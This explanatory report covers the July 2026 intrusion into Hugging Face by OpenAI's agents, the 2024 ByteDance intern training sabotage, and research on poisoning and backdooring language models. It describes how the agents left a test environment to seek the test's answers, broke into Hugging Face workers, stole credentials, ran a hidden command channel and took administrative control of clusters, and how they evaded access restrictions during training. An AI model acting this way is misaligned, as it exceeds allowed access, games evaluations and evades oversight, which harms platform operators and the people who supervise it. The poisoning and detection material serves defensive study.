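### Two ways into the worker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described two "code-execution paths": a dataset loader that ran remote code, and a template injection in a dataset's configuration. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gave a more precise account. According to the extracts that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the first path only read files, through HDF5, and only the template injection ran code. Both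 paths went through the same loader, which took its instructions from the dataset's configuration. Articles written before the timeline, such as Chizhik's *Hugging Face Hacked* (2026), repeat the earlier description.

Neither path depended on a loading script, although "remote-code dataset loader" sounds like one. The correction matters because a ban on loading scripts would not have kept the agents out.

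According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. The next day an agent published a dataset containing an HDF5 file that pointed to files on the worker processing it. When a worker prepared the preview of the first rows, it returned the contents of those files, including environment variables that held credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face says the agents also got the worker's source code this way.

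Later that day an agent used a template to run a command on a worker. The loader evaluated the template without a sandbox. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers, which they controlled through a public Hugging Face dataset. Each worker fetched new commands from the dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results to it. A firewall that blocked unfamiliar websites would have been little help, because a dataset worker would be expected to contact Hugging Face.

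### From one worker to several clusters

The workers ran in pods, groups of containers that Kubernetes manages together. A pod is supposed to have limited access to its node, the machine it runs on. An agent used a worker's Kubernetes permissions to get into a more privileged program on the same node, and from there gained full control of the node. The agents also collected temporary cloud credentials from the metadata service, the internal address that attackers later reached through MLflow.

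Shortly before midnight on 11 July, an agent used a worker's credentials to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. The secret let it list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. Early on 12 July, the agents started pods in two connected clusters, and one of the pods had access to all the files on its node. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

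Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that most did not get the agents any further. One agent, for example, tried to read Kubernetes secrets with a node's temporary credentials and was refused. Hugging Face called the individual weaknesses "familiar" and listed unsafe dataset processing, an exposed metadata service, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. It wrote that a capable human could have exploited the same flaws, although the agents could try far more paths at once.

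### What the agents reached

| | Hugging Face's notice of 16 July | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Internal data | A limited set of internal datasets | Four private code repositories and limited internal data |
| Credentials | Several credentials used by its services | Keys to its VPN, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform |
| Customer data | Still under assessment | Five datasets linked to cybersecurity tests; records of search queries to the dataset server |
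| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering | No effect beyond the five datasets |
| Packages and container images | Verified clean | An unauthorised change to a private code repository, which never reached a release |

The customer datasets were related to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. According to skybrian's extract, they stored challenge solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) states more cautiously that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the challenges and solutions.

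According to OpenAI's report, the agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. They also encrypted a smaller private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. One agent read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models. OpenAI doesn't name the dataset, so it's unclear whether it was one of Hugging Face's five. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the security firm HiddenLayer later recovered 510 files, some stolen in the breach, from two public repositories the agents had used for storage.

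Hugging Face's description of its packages and container images as "verified clean" is a firmer assurance than its "no evidence" statement about public models and datasets. A repository's dated history would normally show that a model had been changed. But the agents had used Hugging Face's signing material to forge at least one access token, and a change made with a forged token might appear under an innocent user's name. Hugging Face's account is strengthened by logs it recovered from an outside machine the agents had used, which it compared with its own. Few victims can make that comparison, but the reconstruction covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

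As far as is known, the agents came closest to tampering with Hugging Face's software on 13 July, when they used a stolen key to change a private source repository. They opened a draft pull request and started the repository's CI/CD workflow, which ran code that sent out a network signal. The pull request was closed without a merge, and no release or production system included the change. The evidence for the theft and for this unauthorised change is therefore at level 3, confirmed intrusion. Nobody has reported an effect on a model.

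### Who was behind it?

On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it. The company thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 20 July, OpenAI was investigating unusual activity by its own agents when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

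OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the intrusion. The agents had left the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI later reported that an internal research model, never intended for release, carried out most of the intrusion, and that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The evidence for this attribution is unusually strong. Two companies found matching credentials and accounts in separate investigations, and OpenAI had little to gain from claiming responsibility for someone else's break-in.

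### How does this differ from data poisoning?

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that a model learns something harmful. Suppose a team collects photos of road signs to train a classifier, and a poisoner uploads photos of stop signs labelled as speed limits. The attack works only if the team trains on those photos and the wrong labels outweigh enough of the correct ones to change what the classifier does.

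The attack by OpenAI's agents took effect when a worker opened the dataset, and it would have worked just as well if nobody had ever trained a model on the data.

Mislabelled data and malicious files also need different defences. The road-sign team could look for wrong labels, but a program has to open the dataset to check its labels, and a malicious file may take over the machine before the check is done. Running that program on an isolated machine would contain the malicious file but do nothing about the mislabelled signs. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Rohit Valia of the company Tumeryk recommends testing open-source models for changes in behaviour. That may help against poisoning, but it would not have detected this intrusion, since no model is known to have changed.

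However, an intruder who controls a processing worker may be able to alter the other datasets that pass through it. That would be a much more efficient way to poison a model than uploading bad photos.

### The repairs, and the end of loading scripts

Hugging Face closed both paths, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters will run, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The change to the alerts suggests that the company had responded more slowly over the weekend than it wanted.

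According to Forkast, Hugging Face also stopped pods from contacting the metadata service, rebuilt the affected cluster from scratch, and gave the tool that connects its clusters a separate credential for each one. These changes probably matter more than closing the two paths, because a loader that accepts many formats from strangers may well have another flaw. They should make it harder for the next intruder who takes over a worker to get any further. Forkast warns that network controls won't help when the flaw is in the processing code. Such controls wouldn't have protected the first worker, but blocking the metadata service, which is also a network control, removes one of the agents' sources of cloud credentials.

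Chizhik argues that anyone who processes outside data needs the same controls as on a CI/CD build machine. The comparison is apt because both run a stranger's input close to valuable credentials. But the attacks on Ultralytics and TanStack suggest that CI/CD controls are themselves weak. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told SC Media that dataset pipelines and CI/CD hooks get the same level of security scrutiny, "which is almost none".

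Hugging Face had disabled previews for loading scripts and then, in 2025, removed support for the scripts altogether in version 4.0.0 of the `datasets` library. Earlier versions had a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that let users allow a script to run. In August 2025 one user asked Hugging Face to keep the setting and leave it off by default, calling that a "nice balance".

The change broke some well-known datasets. In the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user who could no longer load a standard language dataset was directed to a copy without a script. Another user asked Hugging Face for a Parquet version of BIGPATENT, a collection of patents, and was told an update was coming. Converting a dataset once removes the need to run its script on every user's machine. A reply in *Dataset scripts are no longer supported* instead suggests installing a version of the library older than 4.0.0,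 which is quicker but allows the scripts to run again, with the same risk.

Configuration files can also be dangerous, even after scripts are removed. In June 2026, a month before the intrusion, the security firm Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library. According to VPNCentral's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs*, a malicious configuration file could make the library run an attacker's code when a user loaded a model, even with `trust_remote_code` set to false.

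## What happened in the ByteDance training sabotage?

In the summer of 2024 an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, interfered with other people's model training. He has since admitted interfering with a colleague's programs, but he and his former colleagues still disagree about how much he did. A Beijing court ordered him to pay damages, and ByteDance has appealed against the ruling.

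### From the summer of 2024 to the appeal

The intern, Tian Keyu, was a master's student at Peking University. He worked in ByteDance's commercialisation technology team, which develops its advertising technology. ByteDance says the interference took place in June and July 2024. It dismissed him in August.

The case became widely known on Friday 18 October, when messages about it spread through groups on WeChat, China's main messaging service. The next day, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project (quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*), but said reports of the damage were exaggerated.

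On 5 November ByteDance described the case in an internal disciplinary notice, and on 25 November a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted its lawsuit. The company asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to Xu (2024) in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*. Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters, note that Chinese companies often sue employees but rarely sue interns or seek this much money.

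About a week later, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, gave an award to a paper on image generation with Tian as first author. Jiang asked ByteDance and Tian for comment for the article *TikTok owner ByteDance wins outstanding research award at annual ‘Olympics of AI’*, and neither replied.

The court later ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his pay from the internship, according to Huxiu's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026), republished from the news site ifeng Tech. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The damages are one sixteenth of what the company asked for, but the amount is weak evidence of what Tian did, because a court may award less than the claim if it finds less damage or if the company can't prove its losses.

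### What did ByteDance confirm?

ByteDance said the sabotage damaged only one research project. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the company denied any effect on its official commercial projects, online operations or large language models. ByteDance had an obvious reason to reassure customers, since its chatbot Doubao was the most used in China, but its denial is plausible. Even Tian's harshest critics describe damage to research on image and video generation, and none claims he touched Doubao.

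Some press reports don't match the statement. Mo and Goh overstate the incident, describing the lawsuit as one over an attack on the infrastructure for training large language models. Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, understates it, reporting that it had no impact on the project. But according to Chen, ByteDance complained of a significant waste of resources in its November notice.

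### The Hugging Face claim

The Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported a possible method for the sabotage. According to Wu's summary on the technology site TechNode, the intern used a weakness in Hugging Face to put destructive code into models that ByteDance's staff shared. Training then became unstable and fell short of expectations, and the internal investigators couldn't find the cause.

The description is vague, but it could refer to pickle files or another format that can run code on loading. If one engineer saves such a file on a shared cluster and another loads it, any code inside runs with the second engineer's permissions. The first engineer could use this to interfere with jobs that their own account couldn't access. This attack would exploit the way ByteDance's staff exchanged files and wouldn't require a break-in at Hugging Face. ByteDance hasn't publicly confirmed this method.

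### The rumour of 8,000 GPUs

According to the WeChat messages, the harmful code had reached more than 8,000 GPUs and losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated" but gave none of its own. Rogelberg (2024) treats a loss of up to $10 million as an allegation in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*, although the headline presents $10 million in damage as a fact.

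The lawsuit allows a rough check on the size of the loss. Legal experts thought the 8 million yuan claim (about $1.1 million) matched ByteDance's direct losses, including wasted computing power, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that amount pays for 550,000 GPU-hours, which is less than three days on 8,000 GPUs or about four months on 190. The calculation leaves out staff time, and ByteDance may have claimed only what it thought it could prove, but it would probably have asked for more if it had lost tens of millions of dollars.

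### What do his former colleagues allege?

In October 2024, people who described themselves as Tian's former colleagues posted much more detailed accusations on GitHub (translated in ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*). They alleged that over at least two months he stopped other people's jobs, altered the cluster's copy of PyTorch and changed the weights of colleagues' models. They said this harmed nearly 30 employees and ruined almost three months of work. An unsigned web page from December 2024, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, repeats most of this but alleges that the sabotage lasted five months and damaged at least two projects. It asks the research community to reconsider the award but accepts that the paper is technically sound.

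The anonymous witnesses may have had good reasons to hide their names, but outsiders could not check whether they had worked with Tian or had a grudge against him.

The evidence improved somewhat in October 2026, when a document with three named witnesses began to circulate. It alleges that the interference lasted four months and affected an intern's research, which used roughly a hundred GPUs, and a video generation project called Goku. ifeng Tech found that all three witnesses had been interns at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors of the Goku work. They therefore probably knew the projects at first hand, but this doesn't show that their account is accurate, and they aren't neutral because their own work suffered.

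### Tian's account

In 2024 the public learned Tian's position mainly from his opponents. A ByteDance insider told Yicai, a Chinese business news service, that Tian had repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern and reported the alleged defamation to the police.

He gave his own version in a podcast on 12 October 2026. By then he ran a start-up that had raised nearly $30 million, so both he and his critics had a new reason to care about his reputation. He admitted interfering with a colleague's experiments and said he had asked GPT to write a program that made the colleague's program stop or hang. He denied some of the other accusations and denied that he had wanted the computing power for himself. He said he disapproved of how another intern in the group treated people, and described his motive as a simple sense of justice.

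| Account | Duration | Alleged or admitted acts | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | June and July | Tampering with code to disrupt one research project | The company |
| Anonymous posts, 2024 | At least two months, later five | Stopping jobs; altering shared software and weights | Unnamed people who claim to know the events |
| Colleagues' document, 2026 | Four months | Disrupting two research projects | Three named former interns |
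| Tian, 2026 | Five occasions, by hand | Making a colleague's program stop or hang | Tian |

All the accounts describe deliberate disruption of a colleague's training. They differ on how long it went on, how many people it affected, and whether Tian also changed what the training code computed. The last difference matters most for the models because a job that runs with altered code, unlike one that stops, produces a model that its owners may trust.

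### How can altered code spoil training without stopping it?

A training program that does the wrong arithmetic often keeps running, whereas a program that tries to open a missing file usually stops with an error. At each of many thousands of steps, the training program reads some data, measures the model's mistakes and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. If some of the adjustments are wrong, the next step still receives valid numbers, so training continues. The model may still learn, but less well than it should, and the only sign may be a disappointing score.

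In research, a false result can do more harm than wasted GPU time. Suppose a team is testing a new way to generate images that would score 74 without interference, compared with 70 for the old one. If someone alters the code so that the new method scores only 68, the team drops a good idea. Nobody outside the team is likely to discover the mistake, because researchers seldom publish methods that seem to have failed.

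### Why would colleagues think it was a bug?

Training often goes wrong for innocent reasons, as it did with SmolLM3's random seeds. One bad network connection can also hang a job that runs on many machines, because the others wait for the machine that has stopped responding. In research, the new method may not work, so a poor score isn't clear evidence of a fault.

Engineers are therefore right to look for a bug first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sabotage causes one in 1,000 unexplained training failures, and that an intermittent failure is ten times as likely under sabotage as under an ordinary bug. A team that sees such a failure should still put the chance of sabotage at about 1%. If it then notices that only its own jobs fail while similar jobs on the same machines run normally, and this pattern is 50 times as likely under sabotage, the chance rises to about 33%. This is why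 a team can reasonably spend weeks on the wrong explanation, and why it helps to compare notes with other teams.

Debugging also works badly when a person is causing the faults by hand. Engineers usually change one thing, run the job again and see whether the fault has gone. If it disappears because the saboteur stopped for the day, they will credit whatever they changed that day. Tian says he intervened on a few occasions, which would produce this misleading pattern. The anonymous posts allege that he attended the daily meetings about the failures and adjusted his attacks to his colleagues' ideas. If so, their good suggestions helped him avoid discovery.

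The posts also place the alleged changes in the software installed on the cluster, outside the team's own code repository, so colleagues would have found nothing by reviewing recent changes to their own code. A better test is to run the same job in a fresh copy of the software that only a few administrators can change. If the fault disappears, the cause probably lies in the shared installation, though the fault could still be accidental. To establish sabotage, investigators need records that the suspect can't edit, showing which account changed a file or stopped a process.

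### Protecting a cluster from its own users

Most of the defences that would have helped against package attacks, such as cooldowns and pinned versions, keep out strangers' code, so they do little about an intern with a valid account. An industry insider told Lv that ByteDance had failed to isolate permissions, meaning it hadn't limited each person's access to what their work required. The insider also recommended monitoring for unusual activity, but warned that this takes a lot of money and cooperation between departments.

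Isolating users from each other would probably have hindered the conduct Tian admits, since an ordinary user on a well-run cluster can't stop another user's job. It would have been less effective against code hidden in a shared model file, because that code runs under the account of the colleague who loads it. Using file formats that hold only numbers would prevent that kind of attack.

Such controls slow researchers down every day. Teams share files, installations and half-finished models because it is quick, and an intern who needs approval for each of these will get less done. ChinaTalk presents this as a trade-off between a free research culture and the controls needed to stop one intern, which seems fair. Read-only copies of shared software and separate accounts for each project are less disruptive than most alternatives, though, and they also limit what an outsider can do with one stolen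 password.

### Which level of evidence does the case reach?

The case reaches level 3 for disruption, although "confirmed intrusion" is an awkward label for an employee's actions. ByteDance confirmed the interference, and Tian has admitted to part of it. The evidence for tampering with training code is weaker. It reaches level 3 on the word of ByteDance, which alleged the tampering in its disciplinary notice and its lawsuit, but the company was also Tian's opponent in court. Tian has admitted only to making a program stop or hang.

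The sabotage is alleged, but not confirmed, to have affected a model, so the case does not yet meet level 4. It would if colleagues' weights were changed, as anonymous posts claim, and Jiemian's report of unstable training lends that claim some support. ByteDance could confirm the change by publishing fingerprints of the checkpoints from before and after it, or the results of repeating the same training on clean software. It may well have such records from its investigation. Even if the change were confirmed, the affected models belonged to research projects, and nobody has shown that an insider or outsider corrupted the training of a frontier model.

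The sabotage was aimed at colleagues' work, not at how a model would behave once people used it. ByteDance attributes it to anger over how the team allocated resources. The anonymous posts attribute it to a wish to seize the cluster, and Tian attributes it to a dispute over how someone treated others. ChinaTalk speculates, without offering evidence, that a competitor might have paid him. The anonymous posts also allege that he used checkpoints to open login backdoors (hidden ways into the computer system) and attacked colleagues' jobs through them, but none of these accounts alleges that he planted a backdoor in a model's behaviour.

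A person who plants that kind of backdoor needs the model to score well enough for its owners to release it, while someone who wants to hurt a rival project is satisfied with a model that nobody wants to use. ByteDance's engineers started looking for a cause because runs failed and scores were bad. An insider with the access the colleagues describe could have made a subtler change that lowered no scores and so gave nobody a reason to call a meeting.

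## Why is no corrupted frontier training run publicly known?

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that an outside attacker corrupted the training of a frontier model. It may never have happened, it may have gone unnoticed, or someone may have noticed and kept quiet. The attackers in most known cases had goals other than corrupting training, but these cases are poor evidence about attackers careful enough to avoid being caught.

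### Does the claim hold?

A frontier training run is any stage in training a frontier model. The first and longest stage is pretraining, mostly on web text. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. An integrity compromise corrupts such a run only if the run uses what was changed. Planting text on the public web to give a model a hidden behaviour should also count as a compromise, even though the attacker doesn't break into anything.

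Several cases come close. ByteDance's intern disrupted a research project, but the company denied any effect on its large language models. The package attacks on OpenAI and Mistral led to confirmed thefts and tampered software kits, but to no confirmed change in a model. Lasso's researchers could have replaced Llama 2 on Hugging Face, but they didn't, and Meta had already finished training it. In May 2025 xAI announced that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the instructions given to its chatbot Grok. xAI supplies those instructions to a model that is already trained, so the change didn't involve training.

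The hardest case is in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During reinforcement learning in May and June 2026, agents got around restrictions on internet access and on contact with each other. They also increasingly looked for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training run reinforced this behaviour. This was a loss of training integrity, because conduct that OpenAI had tried to prevent shaped what the model learned. No outside attacker was involved, so the case doesn't contradict the claim about outside attackers.

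### Has it simply not happened?

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each does so a few times a year, so even willing attackers would have few chances to corrupt a run. A malicious package, by contrast, can reach anyone who installs it. It therefore isn't surprising that the short public record includes no corrupted frontier run.

Frontier training runs may be within attackers' reach. Malware has already run on employees' machines at two AI developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents started on supposedly isolated test machines and gained full administrator access on a research cluster. They had the advantage of starting inside the company, but an attacker whose malicious package runs on a company's test machine would start from a similar position. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. If so, the low number of cases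 up to 2026 is a poor guide to how many will occur in the next few years.

### Attackers usually want something else

Most of the intruders in the known cases wanted cryptocurrency, credentials or files they could use for extortion. An intruder can start earning from mining within minutes, or sell a stolen key the same day. Someone who corrupts a model has to wait months for its release, and then needs the right person to use it in the right way.

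This explanation has the best support, but the evidence for it is biased towards attackers who get noticed. Cryptocurrency miners slow machines down, and extortionists announce themselves. An intelligence service that wanted a hidden behaviour in a rival country's model would do neither. The ByteDance case also shows that money isn't the only motive for sabotage.

Coding agents may also make tampering more attractive to ordinary criminals. An agent that runs commands on its user's computer can be made to run an attacker's commands, which would give the attacker the credentials that malicious packages now steal. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints could lead to this.

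### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested what many researchers had assumed, that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Under that assumption, poisoning a larger model would take more documents, because larger models train on more data. Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

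The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and repeated each combination three times, which made 72 models.

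Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared, and then wrote nonsense. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. It worked on the 13-billion-parameter model even though that model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, as an earlier study had assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

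Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

The study makes difficulty a weaker explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone could corrupt a frontier model with 250 web pages. The backdoor made models write gibberish, a crude behaviour of little use to most attackers. The largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and reinforcement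 learning that turn a pretrained model into a product. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

Getting text into the training data may be the easier part of an attack. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset.

### Later experiments on lasting and targeted changes

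In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining could survive later training. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both this paper and the 2025 study. The team pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. It then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

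The backdoor survived. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up in a user's ordinary request. With this trigger, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. An agent with a one in 300 chance of producing the command per attempt would score about 10% on this measure. Even that rate is worrying for a widely used agent, which may encounter the trigger many times.

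The most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, as if describing normal behaviour, rather than imitating conversations between a user and an agent. The attack worked better on larger models. With the file-path trigger, its success rate rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

However, this attack used far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues put 2,500 documents at 0.0005% of the data, so 0.1% would be about 500,000. When they used only 2,500, in a single training run, the agent produced the command for 1.4% of requests. They tried the smaller amounts only with the rare string, so it's unknown how few documents the more effective trigger would need. All their models also trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment can't show whether a frontier developer, with perhaps 100 times as much text, would be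 vulnerable to the same number of documents or only to the same percentage.

Fine-tuning studies mostly support the idea that poisoning takes a fixed number of examples, regardless of dataset size. *SilentCall* (2026) found that the absolute number of poisoned examples determined whether an agent learned to make hidden tool calls. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used 100 poisoned examples to make models reveal their fine-tuning data. The share they reproduced almost word for word barely changed when the dataset grew from 2,500 examples to 10,000, staying between 6.48% and 7.51% for one model.

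*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) is an exception. It tested whether poisoned examples could teach a model to answer in German when the user was called Michael. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough and 400 were not. This minimum seemed to depend on the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. The effect weakened once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. In the 250-document experiment, most batches almost certainly contained none, yet the backdoor still took hold. The difference may come from the behaviour being taught or from the stage of training, but either way, the number of poisoned examples needed isn't always 250.

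Poisoning a model is much easier for an attacker who controls the fine-tuning. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open model write vulnerable code. She worked on her own copy, so she didn't have to break into anyone's training run.

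Difficulty probably deters attackers who want a specific, reliable behaviour from a model they can't test. The researchers in these studies could test whether the poisoning had worked on the finished model and try again. An outsider who plants documents on the web gets one attempt and may wait a year for the result. Difficulty is a much weaker explanation for the absence of crude damage.

### Would anyone notice?

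Ordinary tests would probably miss a well-made backdoor. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. In tests without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the malicious command.

Searching the training data is also hard. In the 2025 study, about one in 620,000 of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens was poisoned. A filter might detect gibberish, but it has much less to detect in documents that state a false rule in normal prose.

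Several newer methods examine the finished model instead. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger without knowing in advance what it is or what it does. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 models about 5% of the time. The scanner did less well on backdoors that made models write insecure code, where the output varies. It recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

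*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds phrases related to a backdoor's trigger. For a model with the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT", it produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would have a useful clue but would still have to work out what was hidden in the model.

Other methods work only once the trigger is present. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separates triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly using activity inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the triggers were already known. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms from comparing a model's answers with a safe baseline, but the test used a model known to be backdoored. If nobody types the trigger,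 there may be no strange answer to compare.

In nearly all this work, researchers looked for backdoors that they or their colleagues had planted. A frontier developer wouldn't know whether its model had a backdoor, and the model would be much larger than the largest one Microsoft tested, which had 14 billion parameters. A negative scan is useful, but it can't rule out tampering.

OpenAI's experience suggests that detection can fail even when the signs are obvious. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. One of OpenAI's teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand its significance. The alert that exposed all of this came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. Someone who changed a few training files and left would have produced far fewer signs.

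OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. It calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring helps detect misbehaving agents, but it doesn't show who edited the training data.

Failed attacks would be even harder to discover. If clean training gradually erased a backdoor, the finished model would behave normally and its developer would have no reason to investigate.

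### Would a developer disclose it?

A developer that found tampering before release would have strong reasons not to disclose it. It could discard the affected checkpoint, repair the data and continue from an earlier copy, and no customer would be harmed. An announcement would embarrass the company, worry investors and perhaps help the next attacker.

There is some evidence that AI companies know about many incidents that the public doesn't. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, citing Axios, describes investigations into tens of thousands of incidents involving the companies' models. The incidents include failed attempts, and some happened in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. They concern what models did, not what outsiders did to training, so they don't show that anyone is hiding a corrupted run. The article also reports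 that OpenAI's agents breached a website belonging to an Australian government agency, and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency.

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion two days after the alert and later published a detailed account, which is evidence that a company will sometimes disclose very embarrassing facts. But Hugging Face had already published its own notice and was likely to identify OpenAI eventually. A corrupted training run may have no outside victim to force disclosure, though employees might still talk, as they did at ByteDance.

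The law does little to make corrupted training runs public. Three laws require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. The EU AI Act's duties for such models began in August 2025, and California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version closely follows California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Closest duty to report tampering | Reported to | Deadline |
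|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them, that result in death or bodily injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Similar to California's | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents", such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

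Suppose a developer finds 300 planted documents in its pretraining data, traces a hidden behaviour to them and retrains the model before release. Nobody has been hurt, so California's duty to report changed weights wouldn't apply. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, though it is debatable whether planted web pages would count as such a breach.

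California's SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. No injury is required. The law may therefore apply more readily when a model misbehaves by itself than when an outsider secretly changes it.

Even a reported case might remain unknown to the public, because under all three laws reports go to officials. California exempts these reports from its public records law and requires only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027. That summary might reveal that a case occurred without naming the company.

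### How much does the silence prove?

Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of detecting a corrupted run, and a 30% chance of disclosing it once detected. The chance that the public learns of the run is then 9%, which leaves a 91% chance that it stays unknown. If there were five independent incidents, the chance that all five stayed unknown would be 0.91⁵, or about 62%. There would have to be at least eight incidents for the public to be more likely than not to learn of one.

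With these numbers, someone who thought there was a 10% chance of one such incident should lower that estimate only to about 9.2% if none is publicly reported.

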